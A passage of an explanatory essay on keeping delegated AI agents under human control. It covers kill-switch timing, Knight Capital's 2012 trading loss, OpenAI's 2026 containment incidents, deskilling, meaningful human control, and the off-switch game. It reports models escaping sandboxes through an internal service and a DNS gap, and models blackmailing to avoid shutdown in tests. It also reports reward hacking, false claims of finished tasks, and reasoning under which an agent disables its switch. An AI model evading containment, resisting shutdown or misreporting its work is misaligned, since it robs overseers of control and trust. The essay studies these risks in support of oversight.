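| Instant switch | 10 min | 5 min | 0 s | $150,000 |
| Detection twice as fast | 5 min | 5 min | 35 s | $106,000 |
| Automatic halt once staff notice | 10 min | 0 min | 35 s | $106,000 |
| Automatic detection and halt | 10 s | 0 s | 35 s | $7,500 |

Even an instant switch would prevent less than 4% of the loss. The switch's speed matters only when a program detects the problem and decides to stop the agent, as in the last row, where the 35 seconds account for more than three quarters of the exposure. But such a program will also halt a healthy agent whenever it raises a false alarm.

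The harm may also speed up. If the agent's unwanted spending doubles every five minutes, the exposure rises to about $554,000, and the last 35 seconds cost $49,000 instead of $6,000. The formula also assumes that the halt ends the harm, which it won't if the agent has already passed the task to other agents that keep running, or if the agent can prevent the halt. Its ability to do so depends partly on its aims.

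### Actions that can be taken back

Many actions are reversible at first and become irreversible later. A supplier may let the warehouse cancel a fish order for free until the lorry is loaded, charge for cancellation after that, and refuse it once the lorry leaves. A principal who stops the agent early enough can undo such orders as well as prevent new ones.

She can also create this opportunity by holding orders before they go out. If every purchase waits in a queue for 10 minutes, the company can cancel the last 10 minutes of orders when it halts the agent, and the exposure falls to about $56,000. With a 16-minute queue it falls to zero. The queue reduces exposure far more than a faster switch could, but it also delays the good purchases. A 16-minute wait doesn't matter for salmon due on Friday, but a firm that trades shares could hardly work that way. It makes sense to delay mainly the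 actions that are hard to reverse. The manager also needs a record of what the agent did, kept where the agent can't alter it, or she won't know what to cancel.

Staging limits the rate of harm instead. If the agent handles only 5% of the company's purchases in its first month, the same fault costs about $8,000. The company can then raise the share in steps, checking the results each time. This works only if the small share includes the kind of purchase that triggers the fault.

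Stopping an agent can also do damage by interrupting a task halfway. If the ordering agent has cancelled the salmon order with the old supplier but not yet placed one with the new supplier, stopping it leaves the restaurants without salmon. Programmers deal with this by grouping such steps so that either all of them take effect or none do.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in SMARS, the program that split its customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that settled the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes. More than 4 million trades went through, in 154 different stocks. They left Knight with about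 $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The firm lost about $10 million for every minute of trading. The loss nearly bankrupted it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

The fault lay in a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and they didn't retest the function. In July 2012 they installed code to replace Power Peg on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When orders carrying the signal reached that server on 1 August, Power Peg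 started up and, with no counter to stop it, kept sending orders.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. But the stock exchange programme that needed it didn't begin until 1 August, so the staged installation didn't test the servers with the orders that would reveal the mistake.

Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

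When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise any alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed shares from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares building up were coming from. Staff therefore seem to have spent much of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

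In one attempted repair, they tried to undo the change by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse because the previous version contained the fault, so Power Peg was activated on those servers too. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders even if no one knew what was wrong.

Even a quick person with a switch would have been too slow to prevent a large loss. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate, they passed the limit in less than a second. An automatic block at $2 million would have left Knight with a small fraction of the shares it had to dispose of.

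US law already required controls of this kind. The SEC's market-access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to the markets to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also stop orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. According to the SEC (2013), Knight's case was the first in which it enforced the rule, and the firm agreed to pay $12 million.

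Under the rule, a program does the detecting and deciding before the trade. People still have to work out which controls are missing, and Knight didn't do this in its reviews. It mostly confirmed that its existing controls worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another system used test data in live trading. It changed that system and introduced a checklist, but didn't consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

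### OpenAI's halt system and its pauses

AI developers have the same problem with models they are still training. In July 2026, models in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got around the controls intended to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had been passing messages through an internal service meant for storing software components. The service became unstable and went down on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

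OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's revised safeguards, including a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. The system, called Control Room, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document, explains that the delay occurs because a job's permission to run is cached for a short time. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

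Two features of the design probably matter more than the 35 seconds. First, the halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher has written a stop function into their program. Second, if Control Room itself goes down, the models' output stops too, whereas Knight's router kept trading until somebody intervened. OpenAI's design therefore protects against a broken switch, but it also interrupts good research whenever Control Room fails.

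The earlier steps are much slower. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. An agent doing $10,000 of harm a minute could do about $606,000 of harm over those two periods and the 35-second switch, with the switch accounting for only 1% of it. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

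An incident on 20 September tested this sequence. An agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the settings of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it 3 minutes later, but the job stopped only two and a half hours later. That is about five times as long as the August policy gave staff to decide on the most serious alerts. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. If so, part of the delay came from halting the job rather than deciding to halt it, and a reliable switch could have saved much more time than the formula's example suggests. OpenAI now stops a research job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes the wait for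 a human decision, but neither an automatic stop nor a reliable switch can recall questions the agent has already sent.

OpenAI also stopped much larger pieces of work in 2026. After the July break-in, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In August it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it looked for the cause of the escape and added two independent layers of blocking. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".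 It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of its standards in tests.

These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop valuable research for days or weeks, even at what OpenAI called "great cost". But none of them required stopping a service that customers rely on every hour, which is harder than stopping research. The second escape also raises doubts about how OpenAI decides when it is safe to restart. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades after the July attack had proved insufficient. A company needs to know what went wrong before it can be confident about restarting, even though it can stop without knowing.

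### Why a working switch may go unused

Stopping the agent ends the losses from its fault, but the interruption causes losses too. Suppose the company with the faulty purchasing agent loses $2,000 for every minute that it can't buy anything, and needs two hours to resume buying by other means. The interruption costs $240,000, which is more than the fault did.

A principal who expects such a cost will hesitate to stop the agent. Suppose the warehouse manager suspects that the agent is buying from a fraudulent supplier. If she is right, each hour the agent keeps ordering costs the wholesaler £4,000. Suspending ordering costs it £*S* an hour, whether she is right or not. So she should stop the agent if the probability that she is right is greater than *S*/4,000.

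While the old purchasing clerk still works in the building and can phone in the urgent orders, *S* might be £200, and a 5% suspicion is enough to justify stopping the agent. Once the clerk has left and nobody else knows the suppliers, *S* might be £2,400, and the manager has to be 60% sure. The switch works equally well in both cases, but in the second she would be right not to use it despite a lot of suspicious behaviour. A substitute is valuable even in years when nobody needs it, because it lets the principal act on weaker evidence.

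This kind of dependence can build up without anyone deciding on it, through changes that don't look like decisions about control. The clerk retires, the list of suppliers' phone numbers goes out of date, and the restaurants get used to ordering at midnight. Because the agent forecasts so well, the wholesaler cuts its reserve stock from a week to two days. Each change saves money and raises *S*.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list human dependence and the difficulty of detecting trouble among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. They are concerned with a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation, and argue that delegation alone doesn't amount to this, because people may keep the right to decide and the option of replacing the system. Extensive dependence becomes permanent only if realistic ways to reverse it disappear. The same reasoning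 applies to a warehouse, where taking the work back may depend on being able to phone a retired clerk.

Competition can make stopping even harder, since a company that stops may lose ground to one that doesn't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its work, while its rival Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Anthropic may have been right about its models, but a company that would lose a lot by stopping also has a motive to find that argument convincing. Preferably, someone whose sales don't depend on the answer should decide whether an alarm is serious.

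### Taking the work back

A simple backup controller in an aircraft is a program that is always ready to take over, but for much of what AI agents do, the only substitute is a person. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why that person may not be able to do the job. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and other industrial processes, where automation left operators to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong.

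The first difficulty is that skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have lost the skill to do its work by the time it fails. The failure is also likely to be an unusual situation, which calls for more skill than routine work does. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would not have had that training.

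An operator also needs to know the current state of the process, and learning it takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this. The automatic controls may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it until they no longer could. An ordering agent could likewise make up for a failing supplier with more and more small purchases elsewhere, leaving the manager who takes over with a shortage that had been developing for weeks.

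Her final irony is that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training people, because it gives them the least practice.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas at the end of 2021. The doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points,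 so the true effect could be slight or very large. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study doesn't establish that AI caused the fall, because the patients before and after were different people and the doctors' workload or other circumstances may also have changed. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats such before-and-after comparisons as a reason for further research and concludes that the evidence doesn't show how large or lasting the effects are. The doctors might also have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they were used to a system that pointed out suspicious spots. A manager who takes over from an agent would miss problems either way, but alertness may come back much faster than lost skill.

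A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate had changed significantly from before AI to after it was taken away.

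Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work without AI again. But their trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and what they were learning anyway could have hidden any loss of skill.

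Both studies probably understate the problem for a principal who delegates a whole task. The doctors still held the instrument, looked at every image and decided what to remove. The warehouse manager's agent does all the ordering, so she could go a year without choosing a supplier.

### Keeping people able to take over

The obvious remedy is practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator where that was impossible. She added that a simulator can't prepare anyone for faults its designers haven't thought of, so operators also need general strategies for dealing with unfamiliar situations. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly proposes that organisations require regular, structured practice without the AI in office work, instead of leaving it to individuals. It also argues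 that rules on human oversight should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just the presence of a reviewer.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) gives some idea of what to practise. Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and steer by hand fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Similarly, anybody in the warehouse can still phone in an order, but the manager may no longer know which order matters most or notice that a stock figure can't be right. A drill in which staff phone suppliers from a prepared list would not practise those skills.

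She could also practise without switching the agent off. Once a week, she could work out the day's fish order herself before looking at the agent's, and compare the two. The restaurants lose nothing if her order is worse, and she gets some warning if the agent starts doing something odd. This maintains her judgement, but doesn't test whether the switch works or whether suppliers still accept orders by phone.

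Rotation lets the wholesaler avoid depending on one person who may be on holiday, but it gives each employee less practice. If three employees take turns doing the ordering for one day a month, each gets four days of practice a year, which may be too little. With ten employees, each would get little more than one day.

Taking over the agent's work also requires enough skilled people. If a person needs 6 minutes to place an order, the agent's 200 orders a day would take 20 hours. One employee can place 80 in an eight-hour day, so the wholesaler needs either two more people or a way to manage without the other 120 orders. With a week's stock of rice and tinned tomatoes, it could postpone many of them, and with a list of which products spoil first, the employee would know where to start. The substitute only has to keep the business running tolerably until the agent is back, which remains possible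 even if the agent becomes much better at ordering than any person.

There is little direct evidence that these measures work. The Norwegian trial is consistent with the idea that ordinary work without AI restores lost skill, but the doctors may not have lost any. The case for spare capacity is stronger because it rests mostly on arithmetic. A person who has time to place 80 orders a day can't place 200.

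The wholesaler can gather its own evidence by suspending the agent for a day and having people do the ordering. The drill would show how long the halt takes, how many orders the staff can place and how much the interruption costs. The manager needs that cost, *S*, to judge when to stop the agent. A first drill would cost least on a quiet Tuesday. But an agent can also fail on the Friday before a holiday, when every restaurant is fully booked, and a Tuesday drill gives little evidence of whether three people with telephones could get the fish delivered then.

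## Whether the agent's aims follow the principal's

A drill that tests whether people could do the agent's work for a day doesn't test whether the agent orders what the manager would want on the other days. The limits, the reports and the switch reduce the damage when the agent's aims differ from hers, and she would rely on them less if its aims followed hers closely. Philosophers have worked out what it would mean for an agent's aims to follow its principal's, mostly in a debate about weapons.

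According to *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons could both accept the phrase, but they have never agreed on what it means.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the most influential attempt to define meaningful human control. It adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors when a stranger outside needs help fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. The paper applies both requirements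 to people and machines acting together, which gives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. People must be able to demonstrate and verify that it does so. The condition applies however many devices or layers of software separate a person from the final effect. The system must also detect the facts that bear on those reasons, such as whether children are near a target.

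A system can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. In one well-known case, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An ordering agent could fail in the same way if its developers rewarded it for a low waste figure. An agent that reduces waste and one that reduces only the figure would place identical orders until the second found a way to record spoiled fish as staff lunches. Even after a year of good results, the manager might not know which agent she had.

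The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. An army fails this condition if the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility without knowing the limits. A wholesaler and the company that sold it the agent could easily end up in the same position.

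Neither condition requires anyone to intervene. Tracking concerns what the system would do if the reasons changed, so it can hold for a year in which nobody touches the controls. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on may control nothing, despite intervening all day. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore accept that a weapon could be under meaningful control with no operator involved in the attack, if commanders had planned its use properly. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could deactivate the weapon in time.

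A system can be under meaningful control and still be bad. For example, if a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know can't comply with the laws of war, the weapon's behavior tracks the commander's reasons, and the commander is plainly to blame.

### Near reasons, distant reasons and whose reasons count

A single action can have both immediate and distant reasons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) quotes an example from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio in which a car steers right. The driver's immediate reason is that she wants to leave the motorway, but she also wants to get home, go to bed early and do her job well the next day. A self-driving car might respond perfectly to the immediate reasons, braking for every pedestrian and merging smoothly, but still ignore the passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly.

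An agent that makes many small decisions can easily neglect its principal's long-term aims. Suppose the manager likes to buy some of her cod from a local cooperative so that she has a second supplier if the main one fails. Every hour, the agent finds that the main supplier is a few pence cheaper and buys there. Each order is sensible on its own, but after six months the cooperative has gone out of business and the manager has lost her backup.

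Veluwenkamp points out another ambiguity in "reasons". A motivating reason is the belief and desire that move somebody to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons because the underlying theory of responsibility requires it. Addicts respond to their cravings, but we say they lack control because they can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

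This is a convincing account of responsibility, but it is awkward to apply to delegation. Suppose the manager bans a supplier because she thinks it failed a hygiene inspection, but the firm that failed was a different one with a similar name. An agent that followed the facts would ignore the ban, and in this case that would serve her better. But if it did so whenever it disagreed with her about the facts, she could no longer direct it. She needs an agent that tells her about the mix-up and keeps to the ban until she lifts it.

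It is also unclear whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would settle this case by case, and allow that the reasons may belong to designers or legislators rather than users. Veluwenkamp objects that on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is a reason for everybody. If preventing an accident matters equally for the driver and the designer, a car that tracks this reason isn't tracking either person's reasons in particular, so we can't use tracking to determine which of them is responsible. One could reject those theories or go back to motivating reasons, but Veluwenkamp prefers to use the tracing condition alone to decide who is responsible.

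That solves the problem of blame, but the manager still needs somebody to decide whose reasons the agent follows when they conflict. The company that sold her the agent may want more orders to pass through its platform, the restaurants want full shelves, and she wants little waste.

### Writing the reasons down

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues look for the answer in the principal's roles. Their example is a secretary agent that manages correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. As a supervisor she owes her students time, and as a member of her institution she has to keep unpublished work confidential. These obligations are her reasons because she holds those roles, even if anyone else in them would have the same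 obligations.

Over a week, the agent declines meetings only for good reasons, such as a taken slot or a minor topic, but most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask for supervision at short notice. It also forwards a confidential, unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time to a colleague with a plausible need for it, and the manuscript ends up circulating far more widely than the principal would accept. She might well have approved each of these actions if the agent had asked.

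Baum and colleagues propose that the principal write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. The agent acts within the agenda, and afterwards the principal inspects its actions for patterns, revises the agenda and lets the agent continue.

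The inspection matters most because people can't list all their commitments in advance. The group leader may never have thought to write that students come first, and may realize she believes it when she sees whom the agent has turned away. She also can't reduce the agenda to a closed list of rules. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited press requests, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator.

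Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways the arrangement can fail. In the secretary's case, they might look like this:

| Failure | What happens | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda doesn't mention students | The principal |
| Translation | The agenda gives students priority, but the system can't pass this on in a form the agent can use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent receives the instruction and still turns students away | The provider |
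| Inspection | The records reveal the pattern, but nobody reads them | The principal, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

All four look the same to a student. The principal naturally responds by rewriting the agenda, which fixes only the first.

A company can write an agenda and hold an inspection every month without changing anything the agent does, which creates an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and say their framework can't prevent it but does make it recognisable. A serious agenda gives reasons rather than a list of boxes to tick, and a serious inspection compares the pattern of the agent's actions with those reasons. The principal also remains answerable for harm within her role, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions.

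The reply only partly succeeds. An outsider with access to the agenda and the records could expose a sham, but a company that inspects for show has little reason to invite an outsider to look. Being answerable gives the principal a motive to take control but not the means, so she may owe the students an explanation for something she could not change.

Baum and colleagues conclude that if overseeing a high-risk agent requires an effective agenda, and current technology can't support one, the principal should put off deploying the agent. They cite tests in which agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't, so an inspection that relies on the agent's own account may miss the failure.

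### Control gaps

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think the debate has concentrated too much on who is to blame. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp 2023) denies that there are "responsibility gaps", cases where a machine does something that deserves blame but no human can be blamed for it. Many philosophers worry about such gaps, but the paper argues that the harm is either a blameless accident or one for which designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) adds that the idea of a gap is incoherent, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and nobody can have a reason to do something impossible.

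They think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, such an agent exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable. A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as he sets off, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. There is no control gap when a careful, sober driver has an accident because the sun dazzles her. The acceptable risk can be lower for a machine than for a person, since we may forgive human weaknesses that engineers could have designed out of a machine.

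People can close a control gap by giving the agent more control or by reducing the amount of control it needs. They can give it more control by making it a moral agent in its own right or by putting it under meaningful human control. To reduce the control it needs, engineers can build in barriers, such as software that caps the financial risks employees may take, and regulators can restrict where a machine operates, such as by keeping drones away from built-up areas. On this view, tracking is one remedy among several, and a badly aligned agent may have no control gap if its surroundings are restrictive enough.

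The two camps are closer than they first appear. Baum and colleagues say they aim to close a control gap, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks agree that somebody has a duty to close it. But acceptable risk to others only partly measures a principal's control. An agent that fills the warehouse with turnips endangers nobody, so there may be no control gap even though the agent isn't doing what the manager wants.

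### Would the agent leave its switch alone?

Barriers and switches protect the principal only if they stay in place, and an agent with a task to complete may have a reason to remove them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give an agent a reason to leave its switch alone.

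In one model, the agent moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off. The agent wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

Suppose the ordering agent is considering a large purchase of crab. It thinks the purchase is worth +10 to the manager with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. (*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game in a similar way.) If the agent acts at once, the expected value is

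0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.

If the agent waits and the manager is a perfect judge, she approves the purchase when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 4.8 is the expected loss she prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad. The agent learns about what she wants from her decision without giving anything up, and such information can't make a good decision-maker worse off.

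Real managers make mistakes. If she gets it wrong with probability *p*, whether the purchase is good or bad, waiting is worth

6(1 − *p*) − 4.8*p* = 6 − 10.8*p*.

This is more than 1.2 only while *p* is below 4.8/10.8, or about 0.44. The more confident the agent is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate:

| Agent's probability that the purchase is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Agent waits if the manager errs less than |
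|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 44% of the time |
| 0.80 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

An agent that is certain of what the human wants, rightly or wrongly, will defer only to a human who never errs. Sometimes the agent should bypass the human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child a big red off switch.

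People who approve an agent's actions err mostly by letting bad ones through. If the manager approves everything out of habit, she loses her influence over the agent, and waiting for her is worth 1.2, the same as acting at once. The agent then has no reason to disable the switch or to preserve it, and even a slight loss from delay would give it a reason to disable the switch.

Making the agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because an agent with little idea of what people want asks about everything and makes poor proposals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need to balance the agent's uncertainty against its usefulness.

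The result also depends on what each side knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the agent and the human have different information, the agent may have a reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, the agent might place a large crab order because it knows that every other supplier is about to run out, but have no way to convince the manager in time. She sees only a strangely large order and sensibly cancels it. An agent that expected this would bypass her in order to act in her interest.

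*The Veto Variable* (2026) gathers further objections. Ryan Carey showed that an agent with mistaken beliefs about the human's values or rationality may still resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an agent that can learn what the human wants in some other way may disable the switch first, find out, and then decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) defends a weaker version of the claim. It proves that uncertainty is necessary for an agent to defer to an imperfectly rational human, but not that it is enough.

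I think the most important assumption is that the agent already wants what is best for the human.

The agent in the game pursues the manager's aims, though it may be uncertain what they are. An agent that valued placing orders for its own sake would learn nothing useful from the manager's judgement and would have strong reason to avoid it. The game therefore explains how a well-meaning agent could stay correctable, but not how to obtain one.

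Other proposals try to make the agent accept correction without relying on uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions a framework by Nayebi that ranks the agent's goals in strict order, so that no gain on a lower goal can outweigh a higher one, such as accepting correction. Paul Christiano has suggested that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown might make deference a stable disposition, but whether it does depends on how training works in practice.

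### How well training shapes an agent's aims

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to correct this in older Claude models. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations much like those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

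When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. Conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own dilemmas produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though they looked nothing like the test, where the model itself had to act.

Training on advice also carried over better to other situations. Training on near-copies of the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, while the model trained on advice did best in a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Like the program that looked for snow, Sonnet 4.5 had learned something about the test that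 didn't hold elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training of this kind makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Training models on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which may interest companies that give their agents a brand name.

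So some training generalises, but success on one test is weak evidence about the rest of an agent's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues' results also come from the methods that worked best, so they don't show how well alignment training usually generalises.

Cheating on tasks is a more everyday sign that an agent's aims differ from its principal's. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that a model trained by reward may settle on an unintended solution that earns a high score, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, an agent asked to fix an old bug in a program may look up a later version that already contains the fix.

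NIST has also counted cases of cheating. In the records of models attempting 40 cybersecurity tasks, it found three instances where OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task by finding the solution online, and one where OpenAI's o3 did. It found none for the other models it checked, which included several from Anthropic and DeepSeek. These are all older models. They didn't all attempt the tasks the same number of times, so the counts can't be compared as rates.

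Even rare cheating matters when an agent does a lot of work. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of cheating on each task, it would have about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

### Whether design can make up for poor alignment

For some purposes, system design can maintain control even when the agent's aims differ from the principal's. A spending limit enforced by the bank holds whatever the agent wants, and a halt built into the computers that run the agent doesn't depend on its willingness to stop. If the principal wanted only to avoid ruin, she could employ an agent with terrible aims and restrict it severely.

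She also wants the right amount of salmon, and design helps much less with that, because a cap that stops the agent from ordering too much can't make it use what it knows on her behalf. In the earlier salmon example, even the best cap on a strongly biased agent left her little better off than if she had ordered the same amount every week, while a slightly biased agent did well with no cap.

Some safeguards also depend on the agent's cooperation. Under a normative agenda, the agent is supposed to hand back decisions when it is unsure. This doesn't help if the agent is confidently wrong or prefers not to ask. The manager can reduce this dependence by having a separate program watch for unusual orders and keep the records. She can't eliminate it in open-ended work, because no outside program can recognise every case where she would have wanted to be consulted.

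An agent with good aims still needs the limits. Even one that cheats in fewer than 1% of tasks could do a lot of damage with unlimited access to the wholesaler's bank account. The better the agent's aims, the more freedom the manager can profitably give it, but her tests of those aims are imperfect, so she should keep the bank limit where the agent can't change it.

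## Who can change the system that sets the limits

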